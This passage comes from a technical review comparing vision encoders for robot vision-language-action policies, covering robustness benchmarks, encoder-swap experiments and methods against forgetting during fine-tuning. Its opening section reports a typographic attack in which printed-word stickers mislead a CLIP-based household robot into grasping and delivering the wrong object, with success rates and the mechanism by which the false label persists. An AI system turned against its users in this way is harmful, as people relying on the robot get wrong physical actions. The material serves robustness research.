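Iranmanesh and Liu then tested the effect of printed words on a simulated household robot. Their system is a pipeline of separate modules built around CLIP rather than a VLA. It has to find an object in a furnished home, pick it up and carry it to a named place. A detector called DETIC draws boxes around objects and names them. The system records these names in a three-dimensional map, which a planner uses to decide where to go and what to grasp. The researchers put stickers with the requested object's name on tables, chairs and floors.

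The released version of the robot does not use CLIP for this, and Iranmanesh and Liu report that DETIC does not respond to printed words, so they added a frozen CLIP encoder. It receives the part of the image inside each box, and when the match with the requested object's name exceeds a threshold, CLIP's output replaces DETIC's. They defend this setup as a model of other robots that rely on CLIP, and they report that one of these, the navigation system EmbCLIP, is also vulnerable.

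Of the 1,199 available test episodes, 59 were usable. The robot fails most of the others without any sticker, so a failure there would not be evidence that the attack worked. The attack succeeded in 40 of the 59 episodes (67.8 percent), with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way because the sample is so small. Once the system had recorded the wrong name at some position on its map, the name stayed there after the sticker had left the camera's view, and in many cases the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it.

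This trial shows that a printed word can cause a complete robot system to make a wrong grasp. The 67.8 percent figure should not be applied to VLAs, because they have no threshold at which CLIP overrules another module, and models like OpenVLA keep no map in which a wrong label could persist. A VLA also receives the whole scene rather than a tight crop around the sticker, so the sticker takes up a few image tokens. On the other hand, its language model has been trained to use printed text. CHAI, an attack on drones and ground vehicles that navigate using large VLMs, succeeded in more than 87 percent of attempts according to Iranmanesh and Liu, though its designers optimised both the wording and the look of the signs.

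Indirect evidence suggests that encoders trained without captions are not vulnerable to misleading text in images. SCAM covered vision-language models and the household trial used CLIP, so neither provides direct evidence about DINOv2. But encoders trained without captions seem to carry much less usable information about text, and a policy is unlikely to follow a sign it cannot read. In the comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the model with DINOv2 correctly answered 10.4 percent of questions about text in photographs and the model with the ImageNet encoder 10.7 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for the model with SigLIP.

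Any such protection may be temporary. Siméoni and colleagues tested encoders on pictures of logos. The largest DINOv2 classified 52.9 percent correctly, DINOv3 86.0 percent and the Perception Encoder 93.2 percent. DINOv3, the newer self-supervised encoder, evidently preserves more of what is printed in a scene than DINOv2 does, although recognising a logo is not the same as linking a word to its meaning. Fused encoders probably gain little protection. With DINOv2 and SigLIP joined, the VLM answered 50.5 percent of the text questions correctly, so the words came through SigLIP. Being unable to read text also has a drawback, because a household robot may need to tell salt from sugar by the label.

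### From changed features to changed actions

All of these tests measure the encoder's output or the result of a task that is not robot control. A policy may respond quite differently to the same disturbance. Suppose the tokens shift by a small amount $\Delta z$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the policy's action with respect to the tokens. The action then changes by approximately

$$\Delta a\approx J\,\Delta z.$$

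If the policy's $J$ maps $\Delta z$ to almost nothing, the robot moves as before, even if the shift is large in the encoder's features. A wallpaper pattern that the policy has learned to ignore might have this effect. If $J$ stretches the direction of $\Delta z$, a shift too small to change any label can still put the gripper beside the handle instead of around it. A linear probe has its own $J$, fitted to ImageNet classes, and there is no reason to expect it to match the policy's.

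In the PaliGemma experiment, for example, the same attack on the same encoder cut the model's caption score by almost nine tenths, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 95.9 to 76.0 percent. Guessing gets about half of those questions right, so the second drop is more serious than it looks, but the attack still harmed captioning more.

An attack's success inside the encoder can also be a poor predictor of its effect elsewhere. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) altered images so that an encoder would match them to a chosen word, then checked whether an independent classifier, trained on labels, detected more evidence of the chosen object. For plain CLIP, the correlation between the encoder's match and the classifier's result was practically zero across 300 image-word pairs at each of three noise levels. The correlation was positive, between 0.24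 and 0.51, only within adversarially trained encoders. Yang and Zhou did not test captioning, question answering or control, where the relation could differ.

Tests on still photographs also cannot measure how errors build up over a sequence of movements, or whether the policy corrects a bad movement when it receives the next image.

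## Experiments that exchange one encoder for another

To isolate the effect of the vision encoder, researchers train several versions of one policy design on the same demonstrations, each with a different encoder. In the notation $a=g_\phi(f_\theta(x),\ell,s)$, they replace $f_\theta$ and keep the design of $g_\phi$. They usually cannot reuse the weights of $g_\phi$, because a policy trained on SigLIP's tokens works poorly with DINOv2's. Each version therefore needs its own training run, and the experiment compares the resulting policies.

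SigLIP and DINOv2 differ in training objective, training images, size and number of tokens, so if a robot performs better after one replaces the other, researchers can't tell from the exchange alone which difference was responsible. To test robustness directly, they also need to change the scene after training, which only three of the five main studies did. The other two compared encoders under the training conditions, which provides only indirect evidence about robustness.

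### Fifteen encoders in altered scenes

The broadest test was published in 2023, when VLAs were only beginning to appear. Many roboticists then expected first-person videos of people handling objects to teach an encoder more about manipulation than ordinary photographs do. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel et al.) tested this with 15 frozen encoders. Four came from robotics research: R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP. R3M and VIP were trained on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. MVP was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, mostly frames of hands at work. The other encoders included CLIP, a small DINOv2, its predecessor DINO, and several networks trained only on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet.

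The ten tasks came from two simulators. In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm opens a microwave and two kinds of cabinet, turns a knob and switches on a light. In Meta-World, it fits a ring onto a peg, moves an object between bins, presses a button, opens a drawer and hammers a nail. For each task, the researchers trained a two-layer network on ten demonstrations to reproduce the demonstrator's actions from the encoder's summary vector and the robot's joint readings. They repeated the training for each combination of two camera positions and three random seeds, which produced 60 policies per encoder. They then ran every policy, without further training, in scenes with different lighting or textures, or with one, three or nine extra objects.

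R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard encoders in the training scenes but lost this lead in the altered ones. A small transformer trained with DINO's loss on ImageNet did better than R3M, VIP and MVP under every kind of change except extra objects in Meta-World. The best robotics encoder ranked seventh of the 15 encoders. The smaller MVP had one of the sharpest drops in success rate, from 39.9 percent in the training scenes to 6.6 percent in the altered ones.

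Differences in the amount of training data, its relevance to robotics, model size and the use of labels do not explain this order. R3M and VIP were trained on more than three times as many images as the ImageNet encoders, and those images looked more like what a robot sees as it works. The larger MVP model has 88 million parameters, four times as many as the small DINO transformer that outperformed it. An ordinary ImageNet classifier, which is trained with labels, also outperformed R3M and MVP.

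Three pairs of encoders allowed a cleaner comparison because the encoders in each pair shared training data, training method and approximate size, and differed only in architecture. In two pairs, the vision transformer did much better in altered scenes than the older ResNet design. In the third, trained with MoCo v3, the two architectures performed about equally.

The study's age limits how far its results apply to current robots. Its policies were tiny, received no written instructions and took a single vector per image. The only DINOv2 it tested was the smallest version, which did worse than the older DINO in both the training and altered scenes. Someone choosing an encoder from this ranking would not have picked DINOv2, which later became half of OpenVLA's fused encoder.

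### Segmentation as a predictor of robustness

Burns and colleagues also looked for a property that would predict which encoders are robust. A test on still photographs would take much less work than training and running 60 policies per encoder. They tried success in the training scenes, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, and shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its outline when outline and surface texture disagree. Success in the training scenes roughly predicted robustness, with large exceptions such as the smaller MVP. For vision transformers, probe accuracy and shape bias predicted little. Shape bias correlated with robustness among the ResNets, but the test included only a few of them.

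The best predictor was how well a transformer's attention outlines objects, although nobody had trained it to do so. The measurement uses PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each object. The researchers pass a photograph through the frozen encoder and look at the last self-attention layer, where the summary token assigns a weight to every image token. They average these weights over the attention heads, enlarge the resulting coarse map to the size of the photograph and convert it into a mask. If $A$ is the set of pixels in the mask and $B$ the set that people marked as the object, the Jaccard index is

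$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

averaged over the photographs. Suppose that the mask covers 600 pixels, the object covers 500, and they share 400. The union then has 700 pixels and the index is 0.57. A perfect outline scores 1.

Among the ten vision transformers in the study, those with a higher index tended to have a higher success rate in the altered scenes. This makes sense for changes in lighting and texture, because a summary vector that draws mostly on objects contains less information about the tabletop. The result is less expected for extra objects, since an encoder that attends to objects might also attend to an irrelevant one, such as a box of sugar. Burns and colleagues tested this and found that the encoders with the highest index still had the highest success rates as the number of distractors grew.

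They then tried the predictor on ALOHA, a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. With 50 demonstrations, they trained one policy starting from MoCo v3, an encoder with a high index, and another starting from MVP. For the test, they moved the screwdriver to new positions and changed the direction of the light. The policy with MoCo v3 succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and the one with MVP in none. This result agrees with the simulations but adds little evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap of that size in about 9 percent of such comparisons, and two encoders are too few to establish a trend.

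The correlation could also be explained by differences in how the encoders were trained. DINO and MoCo v3 learn to give similar outputs for versions of an image with randomly altered colours, blur and inverted brightness. MVP's training used no such alterations. An encoder that has learned to ignore colour changes should cope better with new lighting, regardless of how well its attention segments the image. Burns and colleagues conclude that the choice of alterations matters more than the presence of labels. Ten transformers are too few to tell whether good segmentation makes a policy robust or whether the same training produces both.

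Another reason to doubt that the index would work for a VLA is that it measures which image tokens the encoder weights most heavily when building its summary vector, whereas a VLA's language model receives all the tokens and weights them itself.

### Encoder rankings under training conditions

*Patch Policy* (2026) tests encoders in a setting closer to a VLA's, using a small transformer policy that takes all the image tokens from a frozen encoder. The policy was trained separately with DINOv2, DINOv3, WebSSL, V-JEPA 2 and SigLIP 2. WebSSL applies DINO's training method to a huge, unfiltered collection of web images. Each encoder was tested with two kinds of action head. VQ-BeT picks a movement from a learned codebook and corrects it, while Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a movement, much as π0.5 does.

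The four simulated tasks are scored differently. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the score is the share of the target that the block covers. LIBERO Goal, one of the four LIBERO groups, is scored by success rate. In BlockPush and Cube, the score is the average number of blocks, out of two, that reach their places. Each entry below gives the VQ-BeT result first and the Diffusion Policy result second. Both are averaged over three training runs with 100 attempts each.

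| Encoder | Tokens per image | Push-T | LIBERO Goal | BlockPush | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSSL | 256 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 1.68 / 1.65 | 1.68 / 1.73 |
| DINOv2 | 256 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 1.20 / 1.25 | 1.35 / 1.24 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 196 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.91 | 1.46 / 1.60 | 1.36 / 1.30 |
| DINOv3 | 196 | 0.65 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 1.22 | 0.96 / 1.17 |
| SigLIP 2 | 196 | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 1.43 | 1.17 / 1.23 |

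The developers recommend WebSSL and DINOv2 and describe SigLIP 2 as falling short. They also report that the ranking of the encoders hardly depends on the action head. This is mostly true within a task, with two exceptions. On BlockPush, DINOv2 beats SigLIP 2 under VQ-BeT but loses to it under Diffusion Policy. On LIBERO Goal, DINOv3 is slightly ahead of WebSSL under VQ-BeT but behind it under Diffusion Policy.

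The ranking of encoders changes a great deal between tasks, and only WebSSL is at or near the top on all of them. SigLIP 2 comes last on Push-T and LIBERO Goal, but DINOv3 comes last on BlockPush and Cube with both action heads. V-JEPA 2 does much better than DINOv2 on BlockPush and worse on LIBERO Goal. With block counts rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two have nearly the same average over the four tasks, so the advice to prefer DINOv2 depends on which tasks one counts.

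DINOv3's results are a reason not to choose a robot's encoder from tests on photographs. In the linear-probe comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, DINOv3 beat DINOv2 on damaged images and on objects in odd poses. In *Patch Policy*, however, policies using DINOv3 score below those using DINOv2 in all eight comparisons, including the four with a diffusion head. Siméoni and colleagues tested a version of DINOv3 with seven billion parameters, while *Patch Policy* used one of the smallest, and the robot tests changed nothing about the scenes.

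*Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (Sharma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine frozen encoders on a real robot with two arms and five-fingered hands, and found almost no overall difference between the two main families. Every policy used the same transformer architecture, trained from scratch on about 200 demonstrations per task, and attempted each of six tasks 12 times. Average success was 42.0 percent with DINOv2, 42.4 percent with SigLIP and 43.4 percent with SigLIP 2. The robotics encoders R3M and VC-1 reached 17.4 and 26.7 percent, while MVP matched DINOv2 at 42.0 percent.

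These averages are nearly equal, but the scores on individual tasks differ widely. On pouring, DINOv2 scored 81.3 percent and SigLIP 2 scored 35.4 percent. On dispensing soap, DINOv2 scored 50.0 percent and SigLIP 2 scored 93.8 percent. The scores evidently include partial credit, because 12 pass-or-fail attempts per task cannot produce 35.4 percent. With so few attempts, luck could explain a good part of these gaps, but a difference of 40 or 50 points is hard to attribute to luck alone. The experiment does not support a general preference for DINOv2 or SigLIP.

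### Exchanges followed by changed light and added objects

CAIP, the researchers' own encoder, did best in this trial, with an average score of 76.0 percent. It starts from SigLIP 2 and continues training on about 32,000 hours of first-person video, with hand movements in place of captions. For each frame, the training data include the movement of 42 points on the two hands over the next 64 time steps, or roughly two seconds. A small transformer condenses this movement into one vector, and the image tokens, weighted with the help of the written instruction, form a second. SigLIP's loss then rewards the encoder for matching each scene with its own movement and not with the others in the batch. This makes it useful to encode details that help predict where a hand will go, such as the position of a handle.

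Sharma and colleagues then changed the scene for three of the six tasks and three of the encoders. In separate conditions, they added a bulb that threw shadows across the workspace, dimmed the usual lighting, and placed a red book and a toy tower among the objects. The table gives average success rates in percent and, in brackets, the share of the original success rate that remained.

| Encoder | Original scene | Extra bulb | Dimmed light | Two extra objects |
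|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81.3 | 51.4 (63%) | 43.1 (53%) | 52.8 (65%) |
| MVP | 52.1 | 5.6 (11%) | 17.4 (33%) | 9.7 (19%) |
| Encoder of Qwen3.5 | 36.1 | 22.2 (62%) | 24.3 (67%) | 28.5 (79%) |

MVP's sharp drop under added light repeats what Burns and colleagues found in simulation three years earlier. In the usual light, the policy with MVP dispensed soap almost as reliably as the one with CAIP (93.8 against 100 percent). With the extra bulb, MVP's score fell to 8.3 percent and CAIP's to 93.8 percent. A developer who tested only in the original scene would have judged both encoders good for this task.

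Whether CAIP is the most robust of the three encoders depends on the measure. It has the highest success rate under every condition, which is what a user of the robot cares about. But the encoder of Qwen3.5, a VLM, kept a larger share of its original success rate under dimmed light and with extra objects. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a policy that already fails most of the time has less room to get worse. Each average comes from 36 attempts, which are too few to settle small differences.

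The comparison also favours CAIP because its training data include 88 hours from a different robot with hands of the same make as those in the test. None of the other encoders was trained on data from such hands. In a simulator where a single arm works with a simple two-fingered gripper, CAIP's lead shrank to two attempts out of 36. It succeeded in 28 (77.8 percent), SigLIP 2 in 26 (72.2 percent) and DINOv2 in 25 (69.4 percent). Sharma and colleagues did not test DINOv2 or SigLIP, the encoders that most VLA developers would want to know about, in the altered scenes.

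*PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes DINOv2 in an encoder exchange on LIBERO-Plus. Its policy learns from demonstrations and from its own successes and failures. A frozen encoder feeds tokens to a small Qwen language model, which learns jointly to produce actions and to predict an encoder's output for the scene later in the task. In an ablation, the researchers changed only the encoder that processes the current camera images, along with its projector, and trained each version five times. They compared DINOv2, V-JEPA 2.1 (a newer version of V-JEPA 2 with better individual tokens) and LingBot-Vision, a 2026 encoder designed for spatial perception.

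| Encoder | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 97.5 | 82.0 | 40.4 |
| LingBot-Vision | 97.8 | 83.1 | 41.7 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98.9 | 87.0 | 45.2 |

RoboTwin is a set of simulated two-arm tasks whose randomised scenes change several conditions at once. No policy was trained on LIBERO-Plus disturbances or randomised RoboTwin scenes.

On plain LIBERO, the three versions score within 1.4 percentage points of each other. On LIBERO-Plus, V-JEPA 2.1 leads DINOv2 by 5.0 points, several times the variation between training runs. However, gaps in points tend to grow as scores move away from 100 percent. DINOv2 fails more than twice as often as V-JEPA 2.1 on plain LIBERO (2.5 against 1.1 percent) and about 1.4 times as often on LIBERO-Plus (18.0 against 13.0 percent). V-JEPA 2.1 therefore gives the better policy in both settings, but the result does not show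 that its advantage comes from handling disturbances in particular.

The rest of the system also gave V-JEPA 2.1 an advantage. In every version, the language model learns to predict future scenes as V-JEPA 2.1 features, and a V-JEPA 2.1 network supplies the visual input for judging which recorded actions were good. A policy that perceives the present through V-JEPA 2.1 predicts the same kind of features it receives, while one that uses DINOv2 must also translate between two encoders. Some of the five-point difference may come from this mismatch, which could be removed by exchanging the encoders in a policy trained only on the action loss.

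In Zhao and colleagues' other ablations, changes in training raised the LIBERO-Plus score by about ten points, twice the five-point effect of changing the encoder. These runs all used V-JEPA 2.1. A policy trained on demonstrations with the action loss alone scored 76.9 percent. Adding the prediction losses raised this to 81.2 percent, and adding the robot's own recorded attempts, with labels for good and bad actions, raised it to 87.0 percent. The encoder was frozen throughout, so performance can improve considerably through training only the parts that follow it. LIBERO-Plus scores also vary widely between released robot models, but those models differ in much more than their encoders.

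Zhao and colleagues do not report separate scores for the seven disturbances in this comparison, so it is unclear whether V-JEPA 2.1 helped with a moved camera, with sensor noise or with neither. The experiment also did not test SigLIP.

### The same encoders on a small and a large robot model

All of these policies are smaller than a typical VLA. Zeng and She tested encoders on two complete robot models, SmolVLA and π0.5, which is about seven times as large. They removed each model's original encoder, froze the backbone so that it stayed the same in every comparison, and attached another encoder through an interface that turns its output into tokens the backbone can accept. They did this with four encoders, including SigLIP and DINOv2, for a total of 40 training runs. For each run, they measured how far the model's actions were from those in recorded demonstrations.

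SigLIP gave the lowest error on SmolVLA, but on π0.5 DINOv2 was either the best or negligibly worse than the best. A developer who tested encoders on the smaller SmolVLA to save money, then used the best one on π0.5, might well have chosen the wrong encoder.

Both robot models came with a SigLIP encoder, so their backbones had learned to use SigLIP's tokens before the graft. This should have favoured SigLIP in both cases. Surprisingly, DINOv2 could still match or beat it on π0.5, which suggests that a large language model can use tokens from an unfamiliar encoder, provided that the interface translates them well.

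The interface is also the main weakness of the experiment. Zeng and She found that the choice of interface alone can change the error by about half, so a ranking of encoders may partly reflect how well each one suits a particular interface. An encoder that excels at fine spatial detail would lose more of it in SmolVLA's 64 tokens than in π0.5's 256, and this alone could explain why DINOv2 did relatively better on π0.5. The two robot models also differ in training data and image resolution, so backbone size is only one of several possible causes.

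The runs used two or three random seeds per condition, so small differences between conditions are unreliable. The study measured error offline, on recorded images, which does not capture how mistakes build up once the robot acts on its own. The error average also weights all recorded steps equally, although a centimetre matters far more during the grasp than on the approach. A lower offline error usually indicates a better policy, but it cannot be converted into a success rate. Zeng and She did not alter any of the images, so their study provides no direct evidence about robustness.

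### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Encoders trained on first-person video without movement data, such as R3M and the MVP family, did poorly or unreliably in both studies that tested them in altered scenes. High success in the training scenes has repeatedly failed to carry over to other scenes. The studies differ on how SigLIP and DINOv2, the encoders robot developers use most, compare. DINOv2 is ahead in most of the *Patch Policy* comparisons, the two are level on Sharma and colleagues' robot, and which one does better in Zeng and She's encoder swaps depends on the robot model. None of the five studies compares SigLIP with DINOv2 in altered scenes.

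One possible explanation is the form in which the policy receives the image. *Patch Policy* tests this directly with WebSSL by giving the policy either all the tokens or only the summary vector. On Cube, the policies with the summary vector placed 0.23 and 0.21 blocks on average, and those with all the tokens placed 1.68 and 1.73. This difference of about 1.5 blocks is twice the largest difference between any two encoders on that task. On LIBERO Goal, the form of the input made no difference, probably because the robot's success there depends more on recognising which of ten tasks to do than on positioning anything exactly.

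Partial compression also hurts performance. When the developers trained a small network to reduce DINOv2's 256 tokens to 64, the number SmolVLA uses, the score on Push-T fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Reducing them to a single token lowered it only slightly further, to 0.48. However, averaging WebSSL's tokens into one vector barely lowered the Push-T score of the policy with the diffusion head, from 0.80 to 0.79, so the effect of compression also varies with the encoder and the action head.

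The form of the input probably explains some of the contrast between 2023 and 2026. Burns and colleagues used only summary vectors and got disappointing results from the small DINOv2. *Patch Policy* used the tokens from a DINOv2 of the same size and found it among the better encoders. But the form of the input does not explain MVP's fragility. The smaller MVP lost most of its success in the altered simulated scenes, where the policy used a summary vector, and so did the MVP on Sharma and colleagues' robot, where the policy used a full set of tokens.

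Encoder size may also explain some of the differences, because none of the studies compared encoders of equal size throughout. Larger encoders do perform better when the training method is the same. Sharma and colleagues trained CAIP in three sizes, and the average success rate on three tasks rose from 47.9 percent with the smallest to 81.3 percent with the middle one and 87.5 percent with the largest. WebSSL's lead over DINOv2 in *Patch Policy* may also be partly due to size, since the WebSSL encoder has about 304 million parameters and the DINOv2 encoder about 22 million.

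Size is a poor predictor of which encoder performs better when the encoders were trained with different methods. The 22-million-parameter DINOv2 outscored a much larger V-JEPA 2 on Push-T and LIBERO Goal. CAIP's mid-sized version started from a SigLIP 2 encoder and outperformed a larger SigLIP 2. In the simulations by Burns and colleagues, the larger MVP model performed worse than transformers a quarter of its size. Size can exaggerate or mask a difference between two encoders, but it does not explain the rankings in these studies.

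*Patch Policy* offers a third explanation for SigLIP 2's weak results, that training on captions favors language over geometry, which the paper's tasks require. The policies receive goals as images or lists of numbers, never as words, so a caption-trained encoder's language ability cannot make up for its weaker geometry. The explanation fits Push-T, which depends on position. It fits less well with BlockPush, where the policy with SigLIP 2 and a diffusion head beat those with DINOv2 and DINOv3.

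The other experiments hardly test the role of language. Sharma and colleagues gave their robot policies a written instruction, but a policy could mostly infer the task from seeing a lamp or a pair of shorts. SigLIP had a further advantage there because it supplied its own matching text encoder, while DINOv2 and the other encoders without one used CLIP's. Even so, it did no better than DINOv2 on average. Zeng and She's robot models do depend on instructions, and SigLIP won on only one of them. A fair test would use scenes in which several tasks are possible and only the instruction specifies which one to do. LIBERO Goal has this structure, with ten tasks in a single scene, but *Patch Policy* removed the instructions.

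Nearly all of these experiments froze the encoder, which makes the comparison clean and saves a great deal of computation, but is also where they differ most clearly from practice. OpenVLA, for example, retrained its encoder together with the rest of the model. Retraining could narrow the gaps between encoders, since all of them would adapt to the same robot data. It could also erase an encoder's existing robustness, because the demonstrations contain little variety. Burns and colleagues made a limited check in FrankaKitchen, where they raised the number of demonstrations from 10 to 25 and trained the encoders along with the policy, and the encoders designed for manipulation still performed worse.

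## Experiments on freezing or retraining the encoder

Developers who turn a VLM into a VLA have to decide whether to freeze the vision encoder or retrain it during robot training. Retraining lets the encoder adapt to details that matter for grasping, but it may lose some of the general knowledge it gained from web images. Studies since 2024 have measured the drawbacks of both choices, and their results differ on which is worse.

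### How robot training can damage an encoder

During retraining, the error in the predicted actions reaches the encoder's weights $\theta$ through the image tokens $z=f_\theta(x)$:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_z L$$

Image content that is irrelevant to the demonstrated actions contributes nothing to $\nabla_z L$, so training does nothing to preserve it. If all the demonstrations involve the same few objects, none of them cutlery, the encoder can stop distinguishing forks from knives without raising the loss, and updates that improve performance on the robot task can overwrite the weights that encoded the difference. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The loss can also reward shortcuts. If one tablecloth appears only in demonstrations of a single task, tokens that emphasise the tablecloth help predict the movement.

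*ReVLA* (Dey, Zaech and colleagues, 2024) reported an early case in the DINOv2 half of OpenVLA's fused encoder. The evidence came from depth read-outs, which use the encoder's output to estimate how far each part of a scene is from the camera. According to the summary in *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the original DINOv2 features held rich geometry, while the depth maps from OpenVLA's retrained version had little detail and were nearly uniform across the image. A poor depth map proves that geometry is gone only if the read-out was refitted to the retrained encoder, because a read-out fitted to the original features would also fail if the information were still there in another form.

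In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) also compared attention maps from OpenVLA and Qwen2.5-VL, a recent VLM. These maps show how strongly the language model weights each image token when it processes an instruction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL, the weight concentrated on the object that the instruction named, whereas in OpenVLA it spread over the background and irrelevant objects. But OpenVLA's developers started from a different model, so part of this difference may have existed before any robot training.

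Their clustering test makes a better comparison, between OpenVLA and Prismatic, the VLM behind it. The researchers showed each model photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether it saw the object, and took the vector for the object's name from the language model's layers. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane. The three kinds of object formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. These vectors come from the language model, so the plot cannot show whether the encoder itself had got worse.

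Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*. They plotted the encoder's output for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and found blurred boundaries between classes after ordinary robot training in both OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Using linear probes on 100 ImageNet classes, Kachaev and colleagues also found a modest drop in accuracy, from 79.9 percent for the released OpenVLA to 77.5 percent after they fine-tuned it further on a robot task.

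Tests of retained knowledge measure whether the robot still recognises things that were not in its demonstrations. Kachaev and colleagues built VL-Think, a set of simulated scenes in which the robot must put a carrot on the board that shows a named symbol. The carrot is always easy to grasp, so failures should mostly come from choosing the wrong board. VLMs are shown a still image of the same scene and must say where the board is. With public-information signs, the VLM Prismatic succeeded in 62 percent of the scenes and OpenVLA in 24 percent. The rates were 62 and 32 percent with weather icons, and 48 and 29 percent with traffic signs. With colours, both models scored 69 percent, probably because robot demonstrations often depend on colour.

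The two tests differed slightly, since Prismatic only had to answer in words while OpenVLA had to move the carrot. If each scene has three boards, as the wording of the question suggests, OpenVLA's results for signs and weather icons are no better than guessing. That is a severe loss of knowledge, but a robot that cannot recognize a weather icon may still tidy a table well. To find out whether the loss affects control, researchers have to prevent it and see whether the robot performs better.

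### Remedies that limit the change

The remedy in *ReVLA* moves the encoder's weights gradually back to their original values while training of the language model continues. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the retrained ones, the encoders along the way have the form

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta',$$

where $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0. The language model can adapt to the restored tokens as they return. Huang and colleagues object that this takes two training runs, one to produce $\theta'$ and another to undo it.

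Kachaev and colleagues instead add a term to the loss that discourages the damage as it happens. A separate, frozen encoder, the teacher, processes the same image and produces a vector $z_j$ for each image token. The researchers take the corresponding vector from a middle layer of the robot's language model, map it to the teacher's width with a small fixed network to get $u_j$, and reward agreement between the two:

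$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{action}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos(u_j,z_j)$$

Here $k$ is the number of image tokens, and $\lambda=0.2$ worked best. The teacher is needed only during training, so it does not slow the robot down afterward.

They fine-tuned the released OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations with 16 objects and 16 tables. The tests, based on SimplerEnv, used unfamiliar objects and wordings, new textures and image noise, or changed starting positions. The table gives average success rates in percent. The averages in the first two rows were calculated from the paper's scores for individual conditions.

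| Treatment | New objects and wordings | Visual changes | Changed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53 | 66 | 33 |
| Encoder frozen | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle layers aligned to C-RADIOv3 | 61 | 72 | 39 |
| Middle layers aligned to DINOv2 | 57 | 69 | 37 |
| Middle layers aligned to SigLIP | 54 | 65 | 35 |
| Encoder's own output aligned to the teacher | 55 | 66 | 38 |

Kachaev and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 10 percent, but their averages show gains of about 10 percent for visual changes and about 13 and 16 percent for the other two groups. Results got worse in one condition, falling from 23 to 20 percent when the object moved while the robot was working.

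The lower rows make it doubtful that the method works by preserving the original encoder. OpenVLA started from DINOv2 and SigLIP, so if the problem were the loss of their features, they should be ideal teachers. But aligning to SigLIP barely helped, and aligning to DINOv2 added a few points. The best teacher was C-RADIOv3, which was never part of OpenVLA, although its lead over DINOv2 on two of the three groups is small enough to be due to chance. The aligned model also scored higher than the released OpenVLA on the linear probe (82.1 against 79.9 percent), so it seems to have gained new visual knowledge as well as keeping some of the old.

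Aligning the encoder's output left success under visual changes at 66 percent, the same as with no alignment. Kachaev and colleagues conclude that most of the damage arises in the middle layers of the language model, where image and text come together. This suggests that a robot can fail under new textures because retraining damaged the layers after the encoder. Alignment raised the VL-Think score for colours from 69 to 82 percent and for shapes from 40 to 48 percent, but it did not restore knowledge of traffic signs or weather icons. The improvement in control therefore cannot depend much on such knowledge.

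Grover and colleagues keep an unchanged encoder in the robot permanently, beside a trainable one:

$$z=\big[\,f_{\text{frozen}}(x)\;\|\;f_{\text{train}}(x)\,\big]$$

The double bar means that the model joins the two outputs. OpenVLA already has two encoders, so they froze one and trained the other. π0 has only one, so they copied it. They also wrote movements as strings of digits, so that the language model could use its existing knowledge of numbers, and mixed image-and-text data into the robot training. Every version started from a plain VLM and learned from the same robot dataset.

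| Version of OpenVLA | Scenes close to the training images | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.0 | 52.4 |
| Half-frozen encoder only | 55.6 | not reported |
| Digit strings and mixed data | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| All three changes | 78.5 | 76.6 |

Used alone, the half-frozen encoder raised the success rate by about 20 points. Once the other two changes were in place, it added 0.3 points in scenes close to the training images and 3.5 points in scenes with altered lighting, textures, backgrounds and camera positions. Other improvements to the training can therefore produce most of the 20-point gain. The ordinary OpenVLA did better in the altered scenes than in the familiar-looking ones, the opposite of what one would expect if its main problem were overfitting to the training images. The digit strings and the extra encoder also slow the robot down, increasing computing time by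 50 to 130 percent depending on the model.

MAPS, the method of Huang and colleagues, lets all parts of the model change but holds some of them closer to their original weights than others. After each ordinary training step, which leads to weights $\tilde\theta$, the method checks whether a move back towards the original weights $\theta_0$ would also lower the loss. If so, it applies the correction

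$$\theta=\tilde\theta-\lambda_k\,r\,(\tilde\theta-\theta_0),\qquad \lambda_k=\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k-1}{K-1}\right).$$

The factor $r$ is the share of the current distance from $\theta_0$ that the last step added, so $\lambda_k=1$ cancels that step's drift and $\lambda_k=0$ leaves the weights unconstrained. The index $k$ runs over the model's $K$ layers in a fixed order, from DINOv2 through SigLIP and the projector to the language model. The constraint is therefore strongest on DINOv2 and absent at the end of the language model.

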